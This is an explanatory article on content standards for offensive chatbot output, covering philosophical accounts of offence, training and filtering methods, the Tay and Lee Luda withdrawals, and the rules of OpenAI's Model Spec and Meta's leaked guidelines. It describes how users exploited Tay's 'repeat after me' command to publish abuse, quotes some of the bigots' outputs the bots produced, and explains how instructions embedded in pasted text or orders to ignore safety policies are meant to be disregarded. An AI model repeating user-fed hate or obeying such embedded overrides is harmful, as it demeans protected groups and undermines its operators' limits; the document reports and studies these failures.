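# Standards for offensive output from AI chatbots

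## What counts as offensive output and where it comes from

An AI chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, using a model that learned to write from a very large body of text. That text includes abuse, pornography and propaganda, and a chatbot can produce all three. Offensive content is output that people find insulting, disgusting or disturbing, whether or not it harms anyone. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limit offensive content through content standards, which are written rules for what a chatbot may, must or must not produce. Courts and governments also set limits.

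Whether a joke about Catholics is offensive depends on its purpose, its target and where it appears. A Catholic writing a toast for a cousin's confirmation probably wants something gentle about long sermons, and a chatbot that declines has failed at a harmless task. If the user wants to try the same jokes on the only Catholic child in a class, they become a means of bullying. A joke about bishops' hats makes fun of an office, while a joke that believers are stupid insults everyone who shares the faith. In a private chat, the only reader is the person who asked for the joke. The same words from a bank's customer-service assistant would look like the bank's own opinion, and in a homework app the reader may be nine years old.

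According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can rely only on what is observable in the current conversation, and it rarely has information about the user's full situation or what will happen to the output. A content standard therefore needs some rules that apply no matter who is asking. OpenAI (2025) set one in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, which rules out slurs, insults and dehumanising language about people's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Traits like these are called protected characteristics because a law or policy protects people from attack or unequal treatment based on them. The rule allows the example about bishops' hats but not the one about stupid believers. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, including a reorganisation in October 2026, but the worked examples in the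 2025 edition remain useful for distinguishing kinds of content.

### Five kinds of content

People call at least five different things offensive. The last four examples below adapt ones that OpenAI published in 2025.

| Kind | Example | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | A chatbot swears while explaining a tax form | The user, if the user minds |
| Sexual or gory material | An explicit story about two people on a train | The user, and a third party if the output depicts a real person |
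| Insult to an individual | Sarcasm about a colleague who types slowly | The colleague, once someone passes it on |
| Demeaning content about a group | A list of reasons to put Christians in camps | The whole group, including people who never see the chat |
| Discriminatory advice | A flat-share advert that excludes white people | The people whom the user turns away |

Demeaning content treats a person or group as having lower worth than others. Discriminatory content treats people worse, or helps others to do so, because of a protected characteristic. Content is often both, but a politely worded flat-share advert could discriminate by shutting people out of a home without demeaning them.

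Insults are harder to classify because whether they are offensive depends partly on consent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to mock him. The model should do so, and OpenAI counts refusing all or part of the request as a mistake. In another, a pupil wants new ways to taunt a schoolmate for being gay. The model should decline and offer jokes that put nobody down. Unlike the professor, the schoolmate has not agreed to be mocked, and the taunts target a protected characteristic.

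A search for bad words would not show which of these outputs are acceptable. OpenAI's two flat-share adverts are nearly identical, but one excludes white people and the other excludes parents. The model should strip the exclusion from the first but write the second, because parenthood is not among the traits that OpenAI named. In another example, a user asks to see a sentence of antisemitic propaganda from the 1930s and learn why it is harmful. The reply is acceptable if it marks the quotation as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, but reproducing the sentence without criticism is a violation.

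Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination is possible only against disadvantaged groups, as the entry on discrimination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Some think any trait that broadly shapes social life can be a basis for discrimination, which protects majorities as well as minorities. Others think the trait must mark out a group that is badly off. OpenAI takes the first view in the adverts example, since it protects white flat-hunters.

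### Offence, harm and lower worth

Discussions of limits on speech usually start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says the state may interfere with someone's liberty only where this is necessary "to prevent harm to others" (Pomona College, *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*). Harm sets back a person's interests, for instance by making them lose their job or putting them in danger. Offence is an unwelcome state of mind, such as disgust, shame or anger, and may leave no damage. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended offence as a separate ground for limiting speech, arguing that some expression is so grossly offensive that society may restrict it even if it harms nobody (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Freedom of Speech*).

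According to Bestgen's *The right (not) to be offended (Free Speech II)*, Feinberg judged whether offence justified restricting expression by considerations such as how easily people can avoid the expression, how many it offends and how intensely, the speaker's motives, and the expression's social value. Most of these weigh against restricting a private chat, because the user asked for the content, nobody else is reading, and the user can easily close the window. Offence alone is therefore a weak reason to stop an adult from getting a gory story in private, which matters in the later dispute over adult access. It is a better reason for a chatbot not to swear at people who never invited it.

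Harm does not explain every other case, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an employer who fires a woman because she is a woman. She finds a better-paid job and never learns the motive, and her dismissal does not affect the position of women in general. She is no worse off overall, yet most people would still say that the employer wronged her. A defender of the harm view can answer that losing that job was a harm, whatever came after. Others say the wrong lies in disrespect, either in the employer's beliefs about women or in a failure to give her interests their proper weight. That explanation is hard to apply to a chatbot that advises a manager to pass over female applicants, because it is far from clear that software holds an attitude towards anyone.

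Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has an account that does not depend on attitudes. In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014), she argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. In her view, an act that demeans people must express that they are less worthy of equal concern or respect, and it must come from someone with the power to put them down.

The first part depends on social meaning, which Hellman takes to be objective. Context and culture determine it, and a particular speaker or listener can be wrong about it. Seating teenagers at the back of a school bus expresses no contempt for them. When Montgomery, Alabama, made Black passengers sit at the back, the rule expressed that they were inferior because it was part of a whole system of denied rights. Rosa Parks, who refused to move, may never have felt inferior, but on Hellman's view the city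 still demeaned her.

To explain the second part, Hellman compares demeaning someone with giving an order. A boss's order to an employee is still an order if the employee ignores it, but an employee who tries to order the boss around has only made a rude request. Likewise, someone without power can insult another person but cannot demean them. Hellman uses this distinction to explain an exception in US civil rights law that let homeowners refuse lodgers because of race when hotels could not. The homeowner sends much the same message as the hotel, but with less power.

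Hellman was writing about segregation, but the test carries over to chatbots reasonably well. It implies that neither a user's laughter nor a user's complaint settles whether a reply was demeaning, and that the product matters as much as the words. Contempt from a novelty chatbot that anyone can close is nearer to an insult, whereas contempt from a tool that ranks tenants for a large letting agency has the agency's power behind it. OpenAI's 2025 rule kept the test's criterion about the message but omitted the one about power. This makes the rule easier to apply, because a model has little information about who holds power over whom, but it also means that someone with one spare room is treated the same as a hotel chain. Hellman accepts a similar drawback in law, which has to work with general categories and will forbid some acts that demean nobody.

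Not everyone agrees that a message can be a wrong in itself. Someone who thinks we wrong people only by violating their rights or treating them unfairly would object to the flat-share advert because it deprives somebody of a room. They would find it harder to condemn the list of reasons for camps if one person reads it in private and does nothing. Much of the disagreement over how strict a chatbot should be is about cases like that list.

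### How a reply comes about

A limit on offensive output can act at five points, the earliest being the training data. A language model first learns to predict text using material from across the internet, and developers can remove pornography or hate forums from that material beforehand. However, a model trained without examples of a slur will probably be worse at recognising it, or at translating a court record that contains it.

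At this stage the model will continue almost any text in the same spirit. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, changes that. Human raters or another AI model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, produced such pairs automatically. Their model answered each risky prompt twice, once with the relevant safety rule provided and once without it, and training then favoured whichever answer fitted the rules in force.

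The third point is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A company can use it to forbid swearing for a bank or encourage it for a comedy app, and can change these instructions the same day. Pathmanathan and Huang compared rules in the prompt with rules learned through fine-tuning. On a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 80.0% of answers were safe with neither method, 93.6% with the rules in the prompt and 97.0% after fine-tuning. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the prompt did better than fine-tuning, with 87.5% of answers safe compared with 84.5%. Both models are very small by current standards, so the exact gaps mean little for the chatbots most people use.

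The two methods differ more clearly in the resources they need. The larger model used about 2,080 tokens (word fragments) per answer with the rules in the prompt, and about 630 after fine-tuning. But a provider whose rules vary with a user's age or country would need a separately fine-tuned model for every combination of rules, and ten optional rules make 1,024 combinations. Pathmanathan and Huang propose a second network that generates a small set of extra weights for whichever rules apply.

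When they switched off the rule on sexual content in their experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned about that rule less often, but its answers on one of the two test sets stayed safe. They attribute this to earlier training, which had already taught the model to refuse. The term "unfiltered output", meaning output with some or all of the usual limits removed, can therefore cover output from a chatbot with a looser system prompt or from a retrained model, and the two may behave quite differently.

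The fourth point is that filters can be poor at following a standard other than their own. Filters are separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and they check the user's message before the model answers or the draft before the user sees it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested one filter, Llama Guard, on a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky. It scored 0.14 on a scale where 1 means that it caught every harmful post and raised no false alarms. The general-purpose model it is built on scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. The test used social media posts, so it doesn't directly measure how well filters work on chatbot replies. Still, it is another reason not to rely on the exact figures from Pathmanathan and Huang, who used a classifier from the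 same family to judge which answers were safe.

The last step is review, which happens after users have already seen the reply. Staff and software look through conversations or complaints, suspend accounts, and use the failures they find in the next round of training.

A chatbot may not follow its written standard. OpenAI says its own models do not fully follow theirs because training lags behind changes to the rules, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation. It adds that a model that behaves well in training may have learned something other than the intended lesson.

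### Who sets the limits

The law takes precedence over everyone's rules, and it differs from country to country. Within the law, the provider, the company that makes a chatbot available, sets the chatbot's outer limits. A developer is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, usually by writing a system prompt. The user can adjust whatever the others have left open. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's version of this arrangement, in which the company sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work.

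In practice, it matters which limits developers and users can lift. OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither group can change, from defaults, which hold until someone asks for something else. Its rule against abusing individuals is a default, which is why the professor gets his roast. Its 2025 rule against hateful content was a hard rule. The October 2026 rewrite kept this structure. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new edition with an earlier one and finds the order of authority fundamentally the same.

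A provider that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, gives away much of this control. Pathmanathan and Huang, of the University of Maryland, rewrote the limits of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Social networks have had standards for offensive content longer than chatbot providers have, and some of those standards are long. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's. A network receives a finished post from a person and can label it, hide it, delete it or ban its author. It does this on a large scale. Between March and December 2025, the team collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts and 11.9 million moderation labels. A chatbot provider's own model writes the text at a user's request, so the provider has no outside author to ban but can intervene at four points before anyone reads the text. Courts decide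 who is legally responsible for the result.

Providers and networks both have difficulty deciding what counts as rude. Bluesky lets software apply its labels for pornography, nudity and graphic media, but leaves "rude", "intolerance" and "threat" to human moderators. When Majumdar and colleagues had two AI models apply the same Bluesky policy, the models repeatedly disagreed over posts that one labelled rude and the other labelled safe. The first tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and the second the exceptions to it.

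Chatbots differ less from social networks when they post replies directly into a public feed. The same company may train the model, run the network and show the reply to people who never asked for it.

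## Tay and Lee Luda: two early chatbots withdrawn for abusive output

Microsoft opened a Twitter account for its chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, and Tay posted its replies there publicly. The company took it offline in less than a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Nearly five years later, a South Korean start-up, Scatter Lab, withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda about three weeks after launch. Critics held both companies responsible for abuse they could have foreseen, even if users provoked it. That standard has outlasted the technology behind the two programs, which were far weaker than today's leading chatbots.

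### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft gave Tay the manner of a young American woman and meant it to improve by talking to people. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that the company had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Tay also reused text from those conversations in its replies and public posts.

The simplest way to abuse Tay did not depend on its ability to learn. If a user told it to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user wrote next under its own name. Many of the nastiest of its more than 96,000 posts were copies of this kind, according to a report in The Verge that Mind Matters (2018) quotes. Tay also wrote offensive posts without this command. During an unremarkable chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism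 from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". When a journalist at MIT Technology Review remarked that Tay could not even choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, Tay replied with a post accusing Swift of rape.

It is less clear where these unprompted posts came from. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* attributes them to the data behind Tay. Experts cited by the Korean reporter Choi in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy Following Sexual Harassment Allegations* blame users of anonymous forums who deliberately fed Tay hateful content. Oh, in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, argues that Tay turned abusive too quickly for lessons from users to be the main cause. But a program that reuses its users' words can go wrong within hours, so speed alone does not settle the question. The usual account, that users manipulated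 Tay while it was live, fits the copied posts better than the unprompted ones.

Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, published an apology. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes Lee as saying the posts "do not represent who we are or what we stand for". Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. The attackers had exploited a vulnerability, but Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

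Microsoft had some reason for confidence. XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot it released in 2014, was talking to 15 million people through the social network Weibo. But Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that people often turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Microsoft could learn little from those conversations about strangers on Twitter who wanted to make a chatbot say something vile in front of an audience.

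### What Microsoft could have foreseen

Coca-Cola had already run into much the same trouble as Tay. In one campaign, its Twitter account automatically republished other people's posts as cheerful shapes made of text. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes how the news site Gawker set up a bot that fed the campaign passages from Hitler's autobiography, several of which Coca-Cola's account republished. Microsoft could have foreseen the "repeat after me" posts from this case alone. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) wrote that the established state of the art was already better than Tay, though she gave Microsoft credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

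Preventing the other posts was harder. MIT Technology Review's *How to fix Microsoft's offensive chatbot using tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) lists the obvious remedies: ban certain terms, stop the program learning from any single user, keep newly learned material out of public posts, or have a person moderate them. It argues that none of these would have cured Tay's lack of understanding. The maker of Olivia Taters, a small Twitter bot, had found that its posts kept getting past his word filters by accident, so he deleted offensive ones by hand. In an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2016), he said he was amazed at how much Tay posted. If Tay ran for about sixteen hours, as Choi reports, it averaged 100 posts a minute. Nobody could have checked every post at that rate, but Microsoft had chosen it.

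Bot makers disagreed about whether they were responsible for their bots' output. According to Bryson, Tony Veale told a symposium that month that anyone who held him responsible for his Twitter bots did not understand agency. Darius Kazemi, another bot maker, accepted responsibility for whatever his bots said. Rosenberg (2016) reports in *What does it mean to build bots ethically* that Kazemi also made his bots seem as alien as possible, so that an insult from one would hurt less. Microsoft, by contrast, gave Tay a young woman's face.

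The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky made the broadest case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They argued that developers of learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions, cannot be confident how it will behave after release. Developers should therefore expect some bad behaviour, even if they cannot say what form it will take, and the ethicists wrote that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They thought Microsoft should have tested Tay on volunteers in a controlled setting, under something like the ethics review that universities apply to experiments on people.

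They also said human monitoring during the first 24 hours was a minimum and would have kept every offensive post from the public. Monitoring could have done this only if someone had approved each post before it appeared, which would have made Tay post far more slowly.

Under this standard, developers must answer for everything unpredictable their software does, so they may never release software that learns from the public. Miller and colleagues largely accept that consequence, and wrote in 2011 that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". It is easier to defend a narrower standard, that a company should foresee the kinds of abuse others have already suffered. Microsoft also failed to meet this narrower standard, at least for the copied posts.

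### Lee Luda and the borrowed messages

Scatter Lab released Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. According to Choi, the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that Tay seemed to have learned directly from users. Luda would not learn from its conversations until human labellers had marked what was acceptable. Scatter Lab had blocked the route that Microsoft blamed for Tay, but Luda's problems came from material that the company had put in before launch.

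The material came largely from Science of Love, the company's dating-advice app. Customers uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, the messaging service that over 90% of South Koreans use, and paid about $4.50 to learn whether the other person was attracted to them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* reports that Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on around 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of this app and a sister app. The company also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a reply database, and Luda answered users by picking one of these.

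Luda told one user who asked about lesbians that it "really hates" them and found them disgusting. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) reports that it used a racial slur for Black people and expressed hatred of trans people in other chats. Oh adds that Luda also expressed dislike when asked about pregnant women.

The reply database may explain some of this. A woman who texts her boyfriend "yuck, I really hate them" may be talking about mushrooms, but the same sentence is demeaning as an answer to a question about trans people. Some of the original chats may also have been hateful. Oh points out that outsiders cannot tell how much, because Scatter Lab has not disclosed what the chats contained.

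The first public controversy, though, was about users' behaviour. On 30 December a post sexualising Luda appeared on a male-dominated forum, where people then shared tips for drawing it into sexual conversation. Scatter Lab kept the service running and defended it in a statement on 8 January. Luda's remarks about minorities then spread, along with complaints that it had given out real names, addresses and bank details. The company suspended Luda on 11 or 12 January (sources differ). More than 750,000 people had used it by then, or 820,000 by the company's later count.

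### The defence that users did it

Both companies pointed to their users' role in the abusive output, with some justification in Tay's case. Users wrote the words that Tay copied, and some of them intended to cause a scandal. But Microsoft provided the copying function, the account and the audience. Without Tay, the same people would have posted the same sentences under their own names and embarrassed only themselves.

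For Luda, the defence mixes up two kinds of abuse: users' attempts to get sexual talk out of the chatbot, and the chatbot's remarks about lesbians. The users seeking sexual talk were working against Luda's limits, and Kim could fairly say that a list of banned words will never stop all of them. In the screenshot that caused most of the anger, the user asked a leading question, why Luda disliked lesbians, but did not dictate the answer, and Luda had not learned it from earlier users. Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the web portal Daum, wrote that the bigger problem was the company, which should have filtered out discrimination and hatred from the start.

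Scatter Lab had tried some of this. Kim told 채 (2021), in *Lee Luda 2.0*, that about 2,000 people had tested the chatbot for six months before launch, and that the company had banned biased and violent words from those conversations. He admitted that this was insufficient for 820,000 users, about 400 times as many. A pilot that small will miss unusual abuse, but asking a chatbot what it thinks of lesbians is an obvious test, and a tester with a list of protected characteristics would have found the problem in an afternoon.

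The company could also have foreseen problems with its data. In 2016, Ftrain's *Tay This Week's It Bot* included the complaint that machine-learning researchers forget that data comes from a "deeply flawed world". According to Oh, Scatter Lab did sort through its messages, but to remove talk of military service and professional work, which it considered unsuitable for a female student. The mushroom example suggests that contempt is harder to filter out than a topic, but the company could have tried to make Luda decent with the effort it evidently put into making it convincing.

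Kim's defence weakened Scatter Lab's position under the foreseeability standard. Peter Lee had apologised for failing to foresee the abuse, whereas Kim said that socially unacceptable behaviour towards AI was "fully expected". If so, Scatter Lab had released Luda knowing that its safeguards would be tested. Kim also compared Luda to an immature child. Oh objects that this comparison spreads the blame to everyone who talked to the chatbot. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Kim's assurance that Luda did not learn directly from its users.

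### A penalty for the data alone

Press reports about Luda's language led South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, to open an investigation on 12 January 2021. On 28 April it ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. All eight violations it found concerned data. This was the commission's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

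The main violation concerned consent. Users of the two apps had agreed to terms that mentioned "new service development", but the commission decided that they could not have guessed from this phrase that a chatbot would use their private messages. Jo lists other violations in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of people who had left. It had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them.

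The regulator therefore punished the company for how it had obtained and handled the messages, not for Luda's remarks about minorities. If every user had given proper consent and Scatter Lab had handled the data lawfully, Luda could have given the same answers about lesbians without the company breaking the Act. South Korea had no comprehensive anti-discrimination law, but a bill was before parliament, and Lee Jae-woong believed it would have required chatbots not to express discrimination. Civic groups took Luda's remarks to the national human rights watchdog, according to the AI Incident Database's *Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups*. Asia Economy reported that others demanded clear legal rules for AI instead of relying on companies' goodwill.

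Miller and colleagues noted that little in American law required companies to put experiments like Tay through the kind of review that university researchers face.

Later legal action over Luda was also about data. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each and rejected its argument that training the model counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company appealed. In August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that gives companies a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

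### What changed before the relaunch

Days after the suspension, Scatter Lab decided to discard Luda's database and model. It rewrote the terms of Science of Love and asked users for consent again. It also had three people check each piece of training data for discriminatory content because, Kim explained, a sentence like "I don't like that person" can be harmless or discriminatory depending on context.

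Luda 2.0 opened to the public on 27 October 2022. It generated new sentences instead of sending stored ones, which should have stopped it from repeating private messages word for word. The company also added a model that detected abusive users and a system for penalizing them. Seungjin Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, slightly above the 99% target.

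Even at 0.44%, 80 million replies would include about 350,000 unsafe ones, and the first Luda had 80 million conversations within days of its launch. A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary chat, so it is weak evidence of how Luda responds to people who are trying to provoke it.

Scatter Lab kept the young female persona. Its product chief had defended the persona by saying that most of the development team were women and that the main target audience was teenage girls and young women. Oh criticises the company for treating the affair as an engineering problem and for mentioning sexual harassment only once, and vaguely, in its ethics checklist of August 2022.

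Later chatbots have mostly abandoned the two designs that failed. They write their own sentences, and one user's message does not retrain the model for everyone else. Providers also add limits at several other points, from fine-tuning to filters. These measures do not make a public feed safe. The chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025.

South Korean companies also began writing standards specifically for chatbots. In 2023 KISO, the internet industry's self-regulation body, published what it called the first chatbot ethics guidelines from a private organisation (KISO, 2023). Scatter Lab sat on KISO's new-technology committee, alongside the technology companies Naver and Kakao. The guidelines are voluntary, and each member can base its own policy on them.

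## Two companies' written rules: OpenAI's Model Spec and Meta's internal guidelines

OpenAI and Meta have both written detailed content standards for their chatbots. OpenAI has published successive editions of its Model Spec since 2024. Meta kept its standards confidential, but Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it in August 2025. The two companies' rules differed on some requests. For example, Meta's rules allowed its chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, while OpenAI's required the model to decline.

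### Who can change a rule

Each rule in the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has one of five levels of authority. The level determines who can change the rule.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Rules on offensive content at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, not even OpenAI through a system prompt | No sexual content involving minors, no hateful content about protected groups, no support for violent extremism |
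| System | OpenAI, through its own system prompt | No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | A developer | None of the rules discussed here |
| User | A developer or user who explicitly asks | No gratuitous abuse of individuals |
| Guideline | A developer or user, even by implication | No swearing |

The levels also determine which instruction the model follows when two conflict. Suppose a bank tells its assistant to stay polite, and a customer asks for a roast, meaning jokes at their own expense. The assistant should decline, because the bank's instruction outranks the customer's. If the bank has said nothing about tone, the customer's request is enough to lift the default against abuse. A comedy app's developer can make insults the standard style but cannot order slurs about disabled people, because the rule against them is at root level. Text that a user pastes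 in quotation marks has no authority. If a pasted email contains an order to insult the reader, the model should treat the order as part of the email and not obey it.

The limit on swearing is the easiest to lift. A user can lift it by implication, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, but abuse requires an explicit request. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it wants some defaults to change only when someone explicitly asks, so that the model does not act on a guess about what the user would like.

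No one can override a root rule in OpenAI's Model Spec during a conversation. In one of the spec's examples, an instruction with OpenAI's own authority tells the model to ignore every safety policy, and a user then asks for a sexual story about a school pupil. The model should still refuse. OpenAI would have to rewrite the Model Spec to change a root rule. OpenAI made system-level rules more flexible so that it could vary them by product or by the user's age.

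OpenAI's reason for putting hateful content at root level is not obvious. It describes root rules as mostly preventing catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority, and a slur in a private chat rarely involves any of these. One likely reason is commercial, since OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims of the Model Spec, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot showed how widely a screenshot of a racist reply can spread. A more principled reason is Hellman's view that demeaning people can be wrong even if it injures nobody.

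### When context makes content acceptable

OpenAI also sorts disallowed content into three tiers. The tier shows whether a good reason can make the content acceptable while the rule stays in force. It is separate from the rule's level, which shows who can change the rule.

The prohibited tier contains only sexual content involving minors, whether real or fictional. The model must not produce it even when translating or summarising material the user has supplied. It may still discuss the subject factually in sex education, or help with a non-graphic account of abuse someone has suffered.

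Restricted content includes private personal data and instructions that could cause serious harm, such as a precise recipe for methamphetamine. A historian of the drug trade cannot get the recipe by explaining that it is for research. But the model can work on restricted text that the user already has.

OpenAI classes erotica and extreme gore as sensitive content, which the model may produce in appropriate scientific, historical, journalistic or artistic contexts. If a user asks what happens during intercourse, the model should give a plain biological answer, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write one without explicit detail. At the time, OpenAI was exploring how to let adults have the explicit version.

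*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules and shows that the tiers were already in place in February 2025. OpenAI presented this part of the rulebook as comprehensive in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Under the 2025 text, the model must also never refuse unless the rules require it. Offence alone is therefore not a ground for refusal, and over-refusal also breaches OpenAI's standard. For example, the model should write a tasteless limerick about a dead king, even if many people would find it offensive, because it breaks no rule.

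### Hatred, extremism and personal abuse

Under the Model Spec's rule on hateful content, the model should decline to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, but it can offer to discuss religion's role in public life or the history of religious persecution. The model may criticise practices, so it should write a paragraph against "conversion therapy", which tries to stop people being gay or trans, if a user asks for one. OpenAI's example answer includes a note that the criticism is aimed at the practice and does not condemn any religion.

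Extremist propaganda falls under a separate root rule. The model can give a factual account of the Islamic State group, but it must not write a pamphlet to recruit young people. It can instead describe in broad terms how such pamphlets promise belonging and press readers to act quickly. One of OpenAI's examples of an unacceptable reply condemns the group and then supplies the pamphlet anyway. The disclaimer doesn't make the reply acceptable, since a recruiter could delete it and print the rest.

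Abuse of an individual is different because the user can ask for it, as the balding professor does. A user who only complains that a colleague types slowly has not asked for mockery, so the model should sympathise without mocking the colleague.

The professor's roast differs from the pupil's taunts about a gay schoolmate in both consent and the trait being attacked. The examples alone do not show which difference matters more, but OpenAI labels the professor's case as roasting based on non-protected characteristics, which suggests that the trait is decisive.

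If the pupil instead wants taunts about the schoolmate's height, only the default against abuse applies, because height is not among the traits that OpenAI names. An explicit request lifts that default, so the rule, read literally, would let the model write material for a bully. OpenAI also tells the model to consider third parties when it interprets instructions, which gives it a reason to decline. But that reason comes from a general principle about reading instructions sensibly, not from the rule on abuse.

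Suppose a gay professor asks for a roast about being gay. The professor's consent cannot override a root rule, so the model must avoid insults about sexual orientation, though it could still joke affectionately about the professor's life. This rules out some jokes that would hurt nobody. But a model cannot check whether the user is gay, so a rule that depended on this would be easy to abuse.

The two flat-share adverts make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whom they exclude. The model should remove "no white people" but keep "no parents". The rule they illustrate does not mention discriminatory content, so the model has to learn from the example that the rule covers it.

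### Quotations and the user's own text

The bans on hateful and extremist content both make an exception for critical discussion. The difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable reply can be small. In OpenAI's example of antisemitic propaganda from the 1930s, the unacceptable reply gives the date of the propaganda sentence and calls it a common slogan of the time, but does not criticise it.

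The exception for hateful content is narrower than the one for erotica and gore. OpenAI names artistic contexts when it allows gore, but only critical, analytical and educational ones when it allows hateful content. A novelist therefore has clearer permission to request a massacre scene than a convincing speech for a racist sheriff. A sensible model would probably help with both, since a novel can expose racism by depicting it, but whether it writes the speech depends on how it interprets the rule.

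OpenAI makes a further exception for text that the user supplies. The model may translate, summarise, classify or correct such text even if it would not be allowed to write it from scratch. It must not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts, or fetch the text from a link or title. OpenAI mentions content moderation as one of the legitimate uses. For example, a moderator can paste in an abusive post in Polish and ask what it means.

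OpenAI justifies this on the grounds that the user already has the content, so transforming it adds little risk, and that plenty of ordinary tools can do the same job. This reasoning works well for the moderator but less well for someone who wants a racist leaflet translated from English into French, because the translation gives the leaflet new readers. OpenAI could reply that any translation program would produce the same leaflet. It also leaves other ways of dealing with misuse, such as monitoring and blocking requests, to the wider system, because the model often lacks the information to judge.

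### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

These rules and examples come from the Model Spec as it stood in October 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). It made a larger revision on 29 October 2026, reorganising the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

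Several of the documented changes affect how a model would handle a borderline joke. Newsroom America reports a new section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants, and a new default on following relevant social norms. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz found that the company's most basic commitments, which it calls red lines, had not changed, but that its description of the purpose of root rules had shifted to put more weight on privacy and lawbreaking and less on physical harm. The new description does not help explain why hateful content is covered at root level.

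Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin reports a change to the rules on hateful content, extremism, erotica or abuse. Both describe the revision briefly, so some sentences and examples from 2025 may have changed or been removed.

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new edition is that many of its examples have answers that several principles would give anyway. Such examples do little to teach a model what to do in a hard case. The adverts from 2025 are more useful because a reader who knew only the general rule could easily get one of them wrong.

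### Meta's internal standards

Meta's document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The Reuters report on the document appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

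Meta's standards banned hate speech but made an exception for "statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". Meta gave the paragraph about Black people's intelligence as an example of an acceptable answer. Both companies used the concept of protected characteristics, but Meta reached the opposite result from OpenAI.

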